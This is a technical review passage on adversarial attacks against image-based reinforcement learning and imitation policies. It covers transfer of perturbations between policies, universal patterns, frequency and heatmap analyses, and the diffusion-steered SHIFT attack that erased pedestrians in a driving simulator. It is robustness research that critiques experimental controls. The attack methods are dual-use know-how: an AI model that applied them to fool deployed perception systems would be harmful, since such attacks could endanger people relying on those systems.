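Under an l1 limit, perturbations computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm were nearly as harmful as those computed on the target policy itself, for most games and algorithms. These attacks change a few pixels a lot. In Pong, for example, they can add a fake ball, and any policy that follows the ball could respond to it. But a few bright pixels anywhere on the screen might also disturb any policy, so the test needs a control that shuffles the perturbation's pixels.

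Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, included the missing noise condition. Their policies control a simulated robot arm from camera images and learned by copying human demonstrations, so this is not reinforcement learning, but the logic of the test is the same. A single pattern with an l∞ budget of 0.0625 covered all frames. These are success rates for three of their five algorithms, on lifting a cube and on moving a can into a bin:

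| Algorithm and task | Random noise | Pattern made for another policy, same algorithm | Pattern made for this policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning, cube | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Diffusion policy, cube | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| VQ-BET, cube | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Plain behaviour cloning, can | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Diffusion policy, can | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VQ-BET, can | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

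For plain behaviour cloning, the transferred share is 0.25 on the cube and 0.97 on the can. Kalra and colleagues point out that lifting a cube tolerates larger errors, so the transferred pattern may disturb the actions on both tasks but cause failures only on the harder one. Another possible explanation is that the cube policies have network-specific weaknesses while the can policies share a feature. Counting the changed actions, or measuring how far they move, would show which explanation is right.

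Transfer between algorithms could also work in only one direction. On a third task, fitting a square nut over a rod, a pattern made for a diffusion policy cut the success rate of plain behaviour cloning to 0.04, compared with 0.64 under noise. A pattern made for plain behaviour cloning left the diffusion policy at 0.93, compared with 0.96 under noise. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this asymmetry, but the policies may differ in how large a shift they tolerate. Kalra and colleagues do not establish why the patterns transfer. One possible reason is that all five algorithms use the same type of image encoder.

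### From one frame to another game

Korkmaz went furthest from the original conditions, with agents trained by Double DQN (a variant of DQN) on six Atari games. Every perturbation had a Euclidean length at which Gaussian noise did little harm. There were four settings:

- The attack computes a new perturbation in every state, as a baseline.
- It computes one perturbation in a random state of one episode, and the agent receives it in every state of another episode.
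- It computes one perturbation in a random state of one game, using that game's policy, and a different policy receives it throughout another game.
- It computes one perturbation on an ordinary policy, and an adversarially trained policy receives it, in the same game or another.

The table gives the impacts for the first three settings. Each is an average of ten episodes, with standard errors of up to 0.118.

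| Perturbation | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New in every state, elastic net | 0.646 | 0.821 | 0.098 | 0.750 | 0.815 | 0.995 |
| New in every state, C&W | 0.694 | 0.876 | 0.038 | 0.646 | 0.334 | 1.000 |
| From another episode, elastic net | 0.764 | 0.961 | 0.612 | 0.980 | 0.517 | 1.000 |
| From another episode, C&W | 0.118 | 0.649 | 0.019 | 0.956 | 0.228 | 1.000 |
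| From another game, elastic net | 0.496 | 0.816 | 0.910 | 0.993 | 0.312 | 0.946 |
| From another game, C&W | 0.022 | 0.919 | 0.304 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.966 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.078 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.045 |

With the elastic-net attack, the transferred perturbation did more damage than noise in every game, though in TimePilot the cross-game difference is only about twice its standard error. With C&W, cross-game perturbations did no more damage than noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot. The two methods differ most in CrazyClimber, where a perturbation from another game had an impact of 0.993 with the elastic net and 0.036 with C&W. However, a C&W perturbation from another episode of CrazyClimber had an impact of 0.956.

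Korkmaz concludes that the games contain correlated non-robust features, which policies learn regardless of the game or algorithm. The C&W results don't support such a general claim. If every CrazyClimber policy relied on a feature that other games share, both methods could have found it, but only the elastic net did. The elastic net differs in its l1 penalty, which concentrates the change in fewer pixels. A few strongly altered pixels may look like small objects in any Atari game, or may disrupt any network with the same filters. Gaussian noise doesn't closely match such a sparse perturbation, so this test also needs a control with shuffled pixels.

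With both methods, a perturbation from another game did more damage in JamesBond than one from JamesBond itself. This would be surprising if the perturbation targeted something the policy learned about its own game. It suggests a more general sensitivity, perhaps to edges or bright dots.

Pong is a poor test of transfer because almost any directed perturbation reduces the agent to its lowest score. This also limits another test by Korkmaz, who computed a perturbation on one Pong network and applied it to four variants of Double DQN. The impact was 1.0 for all four, compared with 0.002 to 0.075 for noise. The variants differ in the layers after the convolutional ones and in how training selects past experience, so they aren't very different networks. A better test in Pong would shrink the perturbation until a direct attack has an impact of about 0.5, so that a transferred perturbation could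 have a weaker or stronger effect.

### A shift toward one action

Korkmaz also counted which actions resulted from elastic-net perturbations taken from another episode. The share of changed actions that switched to a single favoured action was 0.708 in CrazyClimber, 0.380 in BankHeist, 0.345 in JamesBond and 0.185 in TimePilot. In RoadRunner, 0.279 of the changed actions switched to one of two actions that both move the player left.

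If a pattern means "go left" to the policy, adding it to many different frames should push the policy's choices toward the left in many of them. The lack of a common shift is no evidence against a real feature, though, because a real feature may call for different actions in different situations.

The TimePilot figure is weak evidence. The game's standard version has ten actions, so if the changes were spread evenly, each action would receive about 0.10 of them, and the most common action will exceed that by chance. CrazyClimber's 0.708 is clearly not chance, but a shared feature isn't the only explanation. The network may have a default action that it takes whenever its input is unfamiliar. An experimenter can check this by shuffling the perturbation or adding much stronger noise and seeing whether the same action is still the most common.

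Repeating the favoured action can itself lower the agent's score. In CrazyClimber, the perturbed agent got stuck in one state where almost any other action would probably have freed it. Comparing its score with that of an unperturbed agent that always takes the favoured action would show how much of the impact of 0.980 comes from repetition alone.

### Transfer to adversarially trained policies

For the fourth setting, Korkmaz used policies trained with the method of Zhang and colleagues, which penalises large changes in the policy's output under small perturbations. The perturbations came from ordinary policies:

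| Game | Gaussian noise | Perturbation from the same game | Perturbation from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |

A perturbation computed without the robust policy's weights could still severely degrade that policy's performance. Korkmaz takes this to mean that adversarially trained policies have much the same non-robust features as ordinarily trained ones.

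But adversarial training only protects against the perturbations it prepares for. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* tested a Pong agent trained with the same method against five attacks. The agent kept its perfect score of 21 under all of them at an l∞ budget of 0.01, but its average score fell to between −14.6 and −21 at 0.02. Korkmaz limited only the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which allows an attack to change a few pixels by much more than 0.02. Repeating the transfer test with perturbations inside the training budget would show whether the robust policies kept the old features.

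### One pattern for all states

A perturbation from a single frame works on other frames only if it happens to suit them. A universal perturbation is a single pattern optimised to work on as many frames as possible. Wang and colleagues write it as

δᵘ = argmax over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of E[ L(δ; o) ]

Here o is an observation from a recorded set, and L measures how far the perturbation moves the policy's output. The optimiser averages the gradient of L over a batch of observations, takes a small step in the direction of the average's sign, clips the perturbation to the budget and repeats. If L is the KL divergence from the clean output, the perturbation must start from tiny random values, as in the maximal action difference attack.

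*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* builds its patterns frame by frame instead. The attacker records one episode and keeps the frames where the choice of action matters most. The algorithm then goes through these frames. If the current pattern doesn't change the action in a frame, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that does, and clips the result. It stops when the pattern changes the action in 95% of the frames or after a maximum number of passes.

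One version of the attack adds the same pattern to all four frames in the stack, and it was effective in Atari games at perturbation budgets of 0.006 and above. Because the pattern is identical in every frame, it leaves the differences between frames unchanged, so we can tell without inspecting the network that this attack can't work by imitating motion.

Success on every frame of an Atari game is weak evidence that a perturbation works on other states, because the frames resemble one another. The same paper also tried a simpler method that computes one FGSM pattern from averaged gradients, as Pan and colleagues did in the TORCS driving simulator. In the Atari games, it did about as well as the version with identical frames. On ImageNet photographs, which vary far more, it fooled a classifier at most 30% of the time, compared with 78% for the frame-by-frame method. A stricter test for a policy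 would compute the pattern on one level or screen layout and apply it to another.

Universal patterns can also be used to test whether a policy is biased toward one action. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes CopyCAT, which computes a separate pattern for each target action by maximising that action's average probability over recorded frames. If CopyCAT finds an effective pattern for only one action, a likely explanation is that the policy defaults to that action. If it finds one for every action, the experimenter can test whether each pattern still produces its target action on other networks.

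### Universal patterns that only one policy responds to

A pattern that works in every state of a game may still be specific to one network. Tekgul and Asokan made such patterns deliberately, to identify stolen copies of a policy. For a policy V and an independently trained policy i, they looked for a pattern r that maximises

ℓ( π_V(s + r), a_V(s) ) − 1[ a_V(s) = aᵢ(s) ] · ℓ( πᵢ(s + r), aᵢ(s) )

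The loss ℓ is high when a policy no longer favours the action a(s) it takes on the clean frame. The first term rewards the pattern for misleading V. The second term penalises it for misleading policy i, but only in frames where V and policy i take the same action without the pattern. The optimiser averages the second term over five independent policies.

The tests used A2C, DQN and PPO agents on Pong and the maze game MsPacman, with an l∞ budget of 0.05. The perturbation patterns changed the attacked policy's actions in most frames, and an exact copy of that policy responded identically in nearly all cases. Independent policies, on average, chose the same action as the attacked policy in fewer than half of the perturbed frames, though occasionally one or two of the patterns produced the same action in half the frames or more.

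These results show that game-playing policies can have network-specific responses to a universal pattern. The other policies may still have been harmed, because a policy that changes to a different wrong action also counts as disagreeing, as does a Pong policy that picks a duplicate action for the same move. The score used to select patterns is also lenient, because it multiplies the share of changed actions by the highest disagreement with any one independent policy. A pattern can therefore score high even if only one independent policy disagrees.

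Tekgul and Asokan also made patterns without the second term. In Pong, such a pattern for one DQN made the other DQNs it was tested on choose the same action only 1% of the time on average. The average was 32% for A2C and 56% for PPO. How well a pattern transfers evidently depends on the training algorithm, even when the game and network design are the same.

### What else could make a perturbation transfer

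Two networks can respond alike because they share features or because they share a design. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) compared neural networks with support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, on images of handwritten digits. Perturbations made for neural networks often fooled both other networks and support vector machines, but those made for support vector machines barely beat random perturbations on neural networks, though both kinds of model learned the same task. Policies for Atari games usually share their convolutional layers, greyscale conversion and frame stacking, so a test of shared features should include targets with a different design and different preprocessing.

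Newer benchmarks don't necessarily solve this problem. *ARB4WM* (2026) covers four agents that plan with a learned model. Their learning objectives differ, but they share a basic architecture, model size and training budget. If a perturbation transferred among them, we couldn't tell whether the cause was a shared feature or their shared design.

An untrained network provides a direct control. The experimenter gives it the same architecture as the source policy but random weights, computes a perturbation of the usual length on it, and applies this perturbation to the trained target. The experimenter can find such a perturbation because untrained networks also have adversarial examples, including the residual networks tested in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020). If the untrained network's perturbation harms the target as much as one from a trained policy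 does, learning does not explain the transfer.

This control may be too easy to pass. BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks to tell cats from dogs, starting from different random weights and using different batches of images. Before training, the adversarial directions of one pair were nearly at right angles, as random directions would be. After a single training step, the angle was below 40 degrees, while both networks were still guessing at 50% accuracy. In the linear model with 3,072 inputs, an angle of 40 degrees makes a transferred perturbation about 42 times as strong as noise. (The angles ignore sign, so in some cases the perturbation would have pushed the other network the wrong way.)

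BenShmuel traces the effect to the first layer, where the first weight updates of all neurons, in both networks, point in related directions. A large enough step outweighs the random starting weights, so the adversarial directions follow the updates. The Adam optimiser strengthens the effect because its first step changes nearly every weight by the full learning rate, however small the gradient. The effect may also last, since pairs trained with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.0001 reached about the same accuracy but ended with very different angles. Policies may behave differently from these classifiers, but alignment between networks doesn't require them to have learned anything useful. A better set of controls therefore also includes networks trained for only a few steps and target policies trained with other optimiser settings.

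Networks trained on scrambled rewards would be an even stronger control. The experimenter records frames, actions and rewards from a good policy, then trains one group of networks on this data and another on a copy with the rewards shuffled among time steps. Both groups have the same images, design, optimiser and number of updates, but only the first can learn which patterns go with reward. The experimenter then computes perturbations of equal length on both groups and applies them to a separate, normally trained policy.

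If the perturbations from the real-reward group do much more damage, the difference must come from what those networks learned about the task. If both groups' perturbations do equal damage, the transfer isn't evidence of a useful feature. Equal damage wouldn't rule one out, though, because a network may track the ball even to memorise meaningless rewards. The networks trained on shuffled targets should fit them about as well as the others fit the real ones, or the comparison will mainly reflect how much each group has learned.

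### Measuring transfer with an ensemble

Crawford and colleagues turned transfer between seeds into a number for each perturbed image. To score a perturbation that changes an image x with label y into x′ with the wrong label y′, they proceed in four steps:

1. Train several more networks with the same design and settings as the attacked one, from different seeds. They used four.
2. Average the output probabilities of these networks to get an ensemble output f̃.
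3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon distance (JS) between f̃(x) and f̃(x′). It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.
4. Divide by ρ, the average distance between the ensemble's outputs for a clean image labelled y and a clean image labelled y′.

JS_Δ = JS( f̃(x) ‖ f̃(x′) ) / ρ(y, y′)

Suppose the attack changed a network's label for an image from "dog" to "cat". A value of 1 means that the ensemble's responses to the original and altered images differ as much as its responses to a real dog and a real cat. A value near 0 means that the other networks' responses hardly changed, so the perturbation exploits a weakness of one network.

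To check this interpretation, Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to adversarial images. A network trained with these changes should rely on patterns that survive them. Afterwards, ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong target label 95.1% of the time. Images optimised not to fool the other networks kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the original label. Networks trained on these optimised images also learned little that helped on ordinary images.

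The contrast is large, but the non-transferring images are an extreme case, because the attack that produced them also pushed the other networks toward the original label. They also sit in sharp dips of the loss, where almost any disturbance removes their adversarial effect. Their failure under augmentation is therefore more direct evidence that they depend on an irregularity in one network than that they lack a feature.

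For ordinary attacks, the share of network-specific weaknesses depends strongly on the budget. The table shows the percentage of successful perturbations with JS_Δ below 0.10, for networks trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

| l∞ budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
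|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Most successful attacks on the ordinary network exploited its own irregularities when the budget was tiny, but almost none did when it was large. This trend comes partly from the choice of images. At 1/255 the network still classified 66.5% of them correctly, so the percentage of attacks that exploited irregularities describes only the rest. Many Atari attacks use budgets of 1/255 or less. If policies behave like these classifiers, such attacks may largely exploit weaknesses specific to one network. That would fit Huang and colleagues' finding that attacks transferred across algorithms did the most harm at larger budgets. However, the classifier percentages don't carry over directly, because the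 task and the number of inputs are different.

The measure can't separate out a quirk of the shared design, because every member of the ensemble would have it. A high JS_Δ therefore needs the same controls as any other successful transfer.

### Adapting the measure to policies

Averaging the networks' outputs, as Crawford and colleagues do, can hide a perturbation's effect when policies differ in strategy, which can happen even if they perform equally well. Suppose that on one frame, two policies choose "up" and two choose "down", each with probability 1. If a perturbation reverses all four choices, the average probability of each action stays at one half and JS_Δ is 0, although every policy's action has changed.

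It is safer to compute the distance for each policy first and average afterwards:

D = (1/N) Σᵢ JS( πᵢ(s) ‖ πᵢ(s + δ) ) / ρᵢ

Because there are no labels here, ρᵢ can be the typical distance between policy i's outputs on two clean frames where it prefers different actions. For a DQN, the experimenter has to convert Q-values into probabilities, using a scale chosen separately for each network. Otherwise, a policy with larger Q-values will seem more decisive. Actions with the same effect should count as one. Repeating the calculation with matched noise gives the baseline.

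If all the frames come from the source policy's episodes, another policy may never have visited such situations and may respond erratically to any change. Drawing frames from every policy's episodes reduces this problem. It would also help to report results separately for frames where the policies agree and frames where they don't. Tekgul and Asokan similarly restrict their penalty to frames with matching actions.

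The augmentation test should use only changes that were included in the policy's training and that leave the right action unchanged. Flipping a photograph of a dog left to right still gives a dog, but flipping a Pong frame upside down swaps the actions "up" and "down", and shifting the frame may move the paddle to a position that never occurs in the game.

D measures changes in output, so each policy still has to play full episodes with the perturbation to show whether those changes lower its return. Here too, a difference in strategy can look like a network-specific weakness. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some robot policies learned to turn a peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again, while policies from other seeds behaved quite differently. A perturbation that spoils the timing of the second grasp would harm only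 the policies that regrasp the peg this way, even if it altered a feature that all the policies had learned to use in the same way. Grouping policies by strategy before comparing them would show whether the perturbation transfers within a group.

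## The shape of the perturbation in the image

A transfer test measures where else a perturbation works, but not what it changes on the screen. For an Atari policy, the perturbation is itself an image. It may fall on particular objects, consist mainly of fine or coarse patterns, or recur from state to state.

### How the norm changes the picture

The l1 attack by Huang and colleagues added a false ball below the real one, while their l∞ attack on the same Pong policy spread a faint texture over the frame. Both attacks compute the perturbation from the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input.

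Under the l∞ limit, FGSM uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient g, so a pixel that barely matters changes as much as one that matters a lot. Under the l2 limit, each pixel changes in proportion to its entry in g. The l1 rule changes the inputs with the largest |g| as much as possible until the budget runs out, and leaves the rest unchanged. If g were large on ten pixels near the ball and tiny elsewhere, the l∞ attack would still cover the whole screen, so a diffuse l∞ perturbation is not evidence that the policy's sensitivity is diffuse. Plotting g itself avoids this problem.

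The false ball is more informative than the texture because nothing in the l1 rule favours ball-like shapes. Some clumping is expected because neighbouring pixels pass through the same filters, but the blob also lies where a second ball would draw the paddle the wrong way. To check whether this is a coincidence, an experimenter could repeat the attack on hundreds of frames and record where the changed pixels fall relative to the ball. Averaging the perturbations in screen coordinates would blur any such pattern because the ball moves.

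### Spatial frequencies

Each wave in a perturbation's Fourier transform has u cycles across the frame and v cycles down it. On an 84 × 84 frame, one cycle is a gradual change from side to side, and 42 cycles alternate from pixel to pixel. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, added up the energy at each frequency f:

E(f) = Σ |F(u, v)|², over all waves whose higher frequency, max(|u|, |v|), equals f

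The experiment compared ordinary Double DQN policies with ones trained by the adversarial method of Zhang and colleagues, on RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. It used the C&W attack, with every pixel change below 1/255. The perturbations found for the adversarially trained policies had more of their energy at low frequencies than those found for the ordinary policies, so the adversarially trained policies may be more sensitive to broad, smooth changes.

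The adversarially trained policies were supposed to have certified robustness up to 1/255, meaning a proof that no perturbation within that limit changes the action in a given state. C&W changed actions within the limit, so the states where it succeeded must have lacked a valid certificate. Korkmaz gives no success rate, so it is unclear how common such states are. They could also distort the comparison of frequencies, because the robust policy's average would include only its unusually fragile states. Attacking both policies on the same frames would reduce this problem.

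The experiment had no random-noise condition, and E(f) isn't flat for random noise. There are 8f waves at each frequency f below 42, so the energy of pixel-by-pixel random noise rises in proportion to f, and only 26% of it lies at 21 cycles or below. A curve that rises towards high frequencies can therefore look like a preference for fine detail when there is none. This doesn't undermine Korkmaz's comparison between two policies, but a claim about either policy alone would need a noise curve for comparison.

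Filtering the observations gives indirect evidence about the perturbation's frequency. In tests of agents that plan with a learned model, *ARB4WM* found that JPEG compression and median filtering restored more of the lost return than adding Gaussian noise did, and attributed this to the removal of high-frequency patterns. The filters helped less when the attacker took them into account, so some harmful patterns evidently survive filtering, even if an ordinary attack doesn't find them first.

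### Zeroing one pixel at a time

Korkmaz's other method, KMAP, needs no attack. It sets pixel (i, j) to zero, finds the action the network would now prefer, and looks up how much worse the network rated that action on the clean frame:

K(i, j) = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, argmaxₐ Q(Zᵢⱼ(s), a))

Here a* is the preferred action on the clean frame, and Zᵢⱼ(s) is the frame with pixel (i, j) set to zero. If the preferred action stays the same, K is zero. Adding up K over many states gives a heatmap of the screen.

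In BankHeist, the ordinary policy was sensitive to a patch on the fuel gauge, and the adversarially trained policy to a similar patch nearby. The player loses a life when the fuel runs out, so reading the gauge would help a policy play well. In RoadRunner, the ordinary policy's sensitivity formed several rows in a part of the screen that the agent can't visit. Both patterns are structured, but only the gauge has an obvious connection to the task. The RoadRunner rows could come from an accident of training, or from something displayed there that happened to correlate with reward. The heatmap can't show which explanation is right, or prove that the BankHeist policy uses the gauge to judge its fuel.

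Korkmaz also measured how widely each map spreads, by dividing its l1 norm by its l2 norm. If k pixels share all the sensitivity equally, this ratio is √k, so its square gives an effective number of pixels. Squaring the published ratios gives these numbers, out of 7,056 pixels:

| Game | Ordinary policy | Adversarially trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 1,475 | 24 |
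| RoadRunner | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |

After adversarial training, far fewer pixels could change the action on their own when zeroed. But zeroing a pixel differs from the perturbations in the Fourier analysis. It changes a white pixel by 255 grey levels but leaves a black pixel unchanged, so a black pixel always gets a K of zero. KMAP would therefore miss a policy's sensitivity to a false ball on a black background, because it can erase bright pixels but can't add them.

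A companion method, HMAP, shows how a heatmap can mislead. For each pixel, it computes the cross-entropy between the action probabilities before and after zeroing that pixel. This equals the entropy of the original probabilities, which is the same for every pixel, plus the KL divergence, which measures the change. The entropy is so much larger than the KL divergence that the maps are nearly flat. A perfectly flat map would have a norm ratio of 84, and the eight HMAP ratios lie between 83.916 and 83.999993. In RoadRunner, the values vary across pixels by about 0.04% of their average, yet a colour scale stretched from the lowest to the highest value would still show strong contrast. Subtracting the entropy before plotting would leave only the KL divergence.

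### A direction shared by many states

To look for a pattern that recurs, Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collected gradients over ten episodes. For each state sᵢ, the loss is −log π(a* | s), where a* is the action the policy prefers in sᵢ, and gᵢ is its gradient at s = sᵢ. This is the direction in which the policy most quickly loses confidence in its choice. The method then averages the products of each gradient with itself:

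L(S) = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ gᵢᵀ

The leading eigenvector of this matrix, G_S, is the unit vector with the largest average squared dot product with the gradients. It has the same dimensions as the observation, so the experimenter can view it as an image. (For a stack of four frames the matrix would have about 800 million entries, but a singular value decomposition of the stacked gradients gives the same vector without building it.)

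To compare two sets of states, S and S′, Korkmaz defines the feature correlation quotient:

Λ(S′, S) = (G_S′ᵀ L(S) G_S′) / (G_Sᵀ L(S) G_S)

The quotient measures how well the direction from S′ fits the gradients in S, relative to the best direction for S. It lies between 0 and 1. These are the values when S comes from clean play and S′ from another run:

| Game | Second clean run | C&W | Elastic net | Compression artefacts | Blur |
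|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.992 | 0.950 | 0.726 | 0.906 | 0.266 |
| BankHeist | 0.836 | 0.284 | 0.309 | 0.388 | 0.095 |
| RoadRunner | 0.765 | 0.162 | 0.525 | 0.244 | 0.250 |
| Pong | 0.493 | 0.041 | 0.105 | 0.493 | 0.085 |

In Freeway, two clean runs give almost the same direction. In Pong, the direction from one clean run captures only 0.49 times as much of the other run's squared gradient as that run's own best direction does, so the baseline for Pong results is 0.49 rather than 1.

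The instability may come from the gradients' lengths. When the policy is nearly certain of its action, gᵢ is close to zero, so a few frames where two actions are almost tied can dominate the average, and these frames differ between episodes. Moving objects could also contribute, since Pong's ball crosses the whole screen while the player's chicken in Freeway stays in one column. Rescaling every gradient to length 1 would test the first explanation, and centring Pong's frames on the ball would test the second.

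Korkmaz does not include random noise in any comparison that uses this quotient. Korkmaz attributes the extra fall under attack to changes in the policy's non-robust features, but an attacked agent also reaches different states. Random noise of the same size as the attack would show how far any disturbance that large moves the direction. The experimenter could also recompute the gradients on clean versions of the frames from attacked episodes. If the quotient stayed low, the different states alone would explain the fall.

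The quotient can be high even when no single direction explains most of the policy's sensitivity. To measure the share that one direction explains, the experimenter has to divide the largest eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues. In a related measurement, Wang and colleagues extracted 32 directions from 600 perturbations of DreamerV3, each with 12,288 values. Those directions held over 95% of the energy on every task. For 600 patterns of independent random noise, the top 32 directions would hold only about 8%.

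Perturbations of this agent therefore share a lot of structure, partly because of the network's design. Wang and colleagues explain that the agent reads the image through an internal state much smaller than the image, which limits the directions the gradient can take in any one frame. Those directions also change slowly because successive frames look alike. An untrained network with the same narrow internal state might show a similar concentration. Running the analysis on such a network, with the same frames, would separate the effects of design and learning.

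### Patterns that come from the filters or the attack

Convolutional layers can leave a grid in the gradient. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses Atari policies with a common first layer, whose 8 × 8 pixel filters move in steps of four. Along each axis, two filter positions cover each pixel away from the border. The pixel is multiplied by the filter weights numbered r and r + 4, where r is the remainder when its position is divided by four. Pixels four apart therefore share the same weights, and the gradient tends to repeat every four pixels. On an 84-pixel frame, its spectrum would have peaks at 21 and 42 cycles.

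This may be relevant to a KMAP result from Freeway. The ordinary policy was sensitive in the area where the agent plays, but the adversarially trained policy's sensitivity map was a plain grid. Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training separates a policy's weaknesses from the features relevant to good play. If the grid lines are four pixels apart, the filters are a simpler explanation for the grid.

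The attack method also affects how the perturbation looks. He et al. compared images from six attacks on Pong and Chopper Command. FGSM left obvious noise, while a generative network made more natural-looking changes. One detector flagged 83% of FGSM frames in Pong but only 45% of frames from their own attack, which generates each perturbation with a transformer. The white-box versions of both attacks still cut a DQN's score from about 20 to below −20, so a perturbation's appearance is evidently a poor guide to how much harm it does.

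Median filtering seems to separate the same two attacks. With the filter, the DQN scored 17.65 under FGSM and 2.97 under the transformer's attack. But He and colleagues don't specify whether these were white-box attacks. The DQN scored 18.38 under black-box FGSM even without the filter, so the filter may have had little damage to undo.

Human judgment adds a further bias, because people readily see faces and objects in random patterns. An experimenter who expects a second ball will probably find one somewhere in a hundred perturbations. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe their perturbations in the survival game Crafter as concentrated on "task-relevant regions", based on six frames. The description may be right, but someone who doesn't know which attack made each image should check it.

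In a blind rating, a rater who knows the game could look at one perturbation and two frames, and guess which frame the perturbation belongs to. A rater who guessed at random would get at least 32 out of 50 right only about 3% of the time. The set should include matched noise, because clipping leaves a faint negative of the frame that could reveal the answer. It should also include perturbations made for an untrained network, and noise with the same spatial frequencies. If raters match these controls to their frames just as well, their success with the real perturbations is not evidence of what the policy learned.

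If the positions of the objects are known, the experimenter can use a calculation instead of raters. Suppose the ball and paddles, with a small margin, cover 2% of the frame and contain 20% of the perturbation's squared size. The perturbation is then ten times as concentrated there as evenly spread noise. The experimenter can repeat the calculation for matched noise and for the untrained network, and can draw all the heatmaps with the same colour scale.

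### Perturbations that change the scene

Some attacks alter what the picture depicts. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a perturbation as changing the scene's meaning if, of all the frames the game can actually produce, the one closest to the altered frame isn't the true frame. Moving the ball in Pong meets this definition, but faint noise normally doesn't because the true frame remains the closest.

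The SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. The model is trained on clean play to predict the next frame from recent frames and actions. During the attack, SHIFT uses the agent's Q-values to steer each step towards frames that make the agent choose a bad action, and a second network to move the picture back towards realistic frames. One version, SHIFT-O, generates frames from the true history. In a driving simulator, it removed pedestrians from a crossing. Another version, SHIFT-I, continues from the false frames the agent has already seen, and it made the car appear to have passed the crossing.

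One experiment on Freeway used an agent that cleans its observations with a diffusion model. PGD with a budget of 15/255 changed 3.2% of the agent's actions and gave a return of 29.0. Rotating the image by one degree changed 26.9% of actions and gave a return of 27.2. SHIFT-O changed slightly fewer actions (22.8%) but lowered the return further, to 21.8, while SHIFT-I changed 51.4% and lowered it to 10.6. The defence removes noise-like patterns, so PGD's small effect here doesn't mean that it would have a small effect on an undefended policy.

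SHIFT-O's frames were also much closer to the originals than PGD's, scoring 0.999 against 0.746 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Changing a small object can affect the agent more than adding a strong texture over the whole screen.

These perturbations reveal little about hidden weaknesses in a network. A driving policy that continues because it sees an empty crossing is responding sensibly to false information, as any policy that trusts its current observation would. The picture is meaningful because the generator learned to draw realistic scenes, so its meaning isn't evidence about the policy either. Huang and colleagues' false ball is better evidence in this respect, since their attack had no model of what Pong looks like. For SHIFT, the equivalent of matched noise is a frame from the same generator, produced without steering by Q-values. If such frames did as much harm, the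 agent would simply be vulnerable to the generator's mistakes.

### Blur, rotation and other natural changes

A perturbation can be harmful without being computed from the policy's gradient. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) uses simple image operations, such as blurring, shifting and rotating. Korkmaz compared them with C&W by impact and by LPIPS, which uses the internal activations of an image network to estimate roughly how different two pictures look to people.

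| Change | Pong impact | Pong LPIPS | JamesBond impact | JamesBond LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.451 | 0.262 |
| Median blur | 1.000 | 0.035 | 0.635 | 0.071 |
| Rotation | 0.990 | 0.102 | 0.635 | 0.028 |
| Shift by one to three pixels in total | 1.000 | 0.246 | 0.865 | 0.065 |
| Perspective change | 0.996 | 0.014 | 0.865 | 0.012 |

The natural changes did about as much damage as C&W in Pong, and more in JamesBond, at smaller LPIPS distances. Korkmaz concludes that harmful directions are abundant. This is consistent with the finding that random noise is nearly harmless, because the natural changes are far from random. A rotation, for example, moves every edge in the picture together. The natural changes may also be much larger than the C&W perturbations in Euclidean length. Testing random noise of the same Euclidean length as the difference between the rotated and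 original frames would show how much of the harm comes from size alone.

The operations don't depend on the policy, but Korkmaz varied their strength between games, with rotations from 1.4 to 5 degrees. In Riverraid, the brightness and contrast change multiplied each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracted 275, which turns every pixel darker than about 115 black once values are clipped to the range from 0 to 255. Its LPIPS distance was still only 0.215, lower than the 0.271 for C&W, so a low LPIPS distance doesn't guarantee that a change is hard to see.

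The principal direction doesn't track harm reliably either. In Pong, compression artefacts had an impact of 0.962, but in the later experiment with the same kind of change, the quotient was 0.493, the same as for a second clean run. Korkmaz describes the two maps as similar but with the signs reversed. The reversal has no significance, because an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

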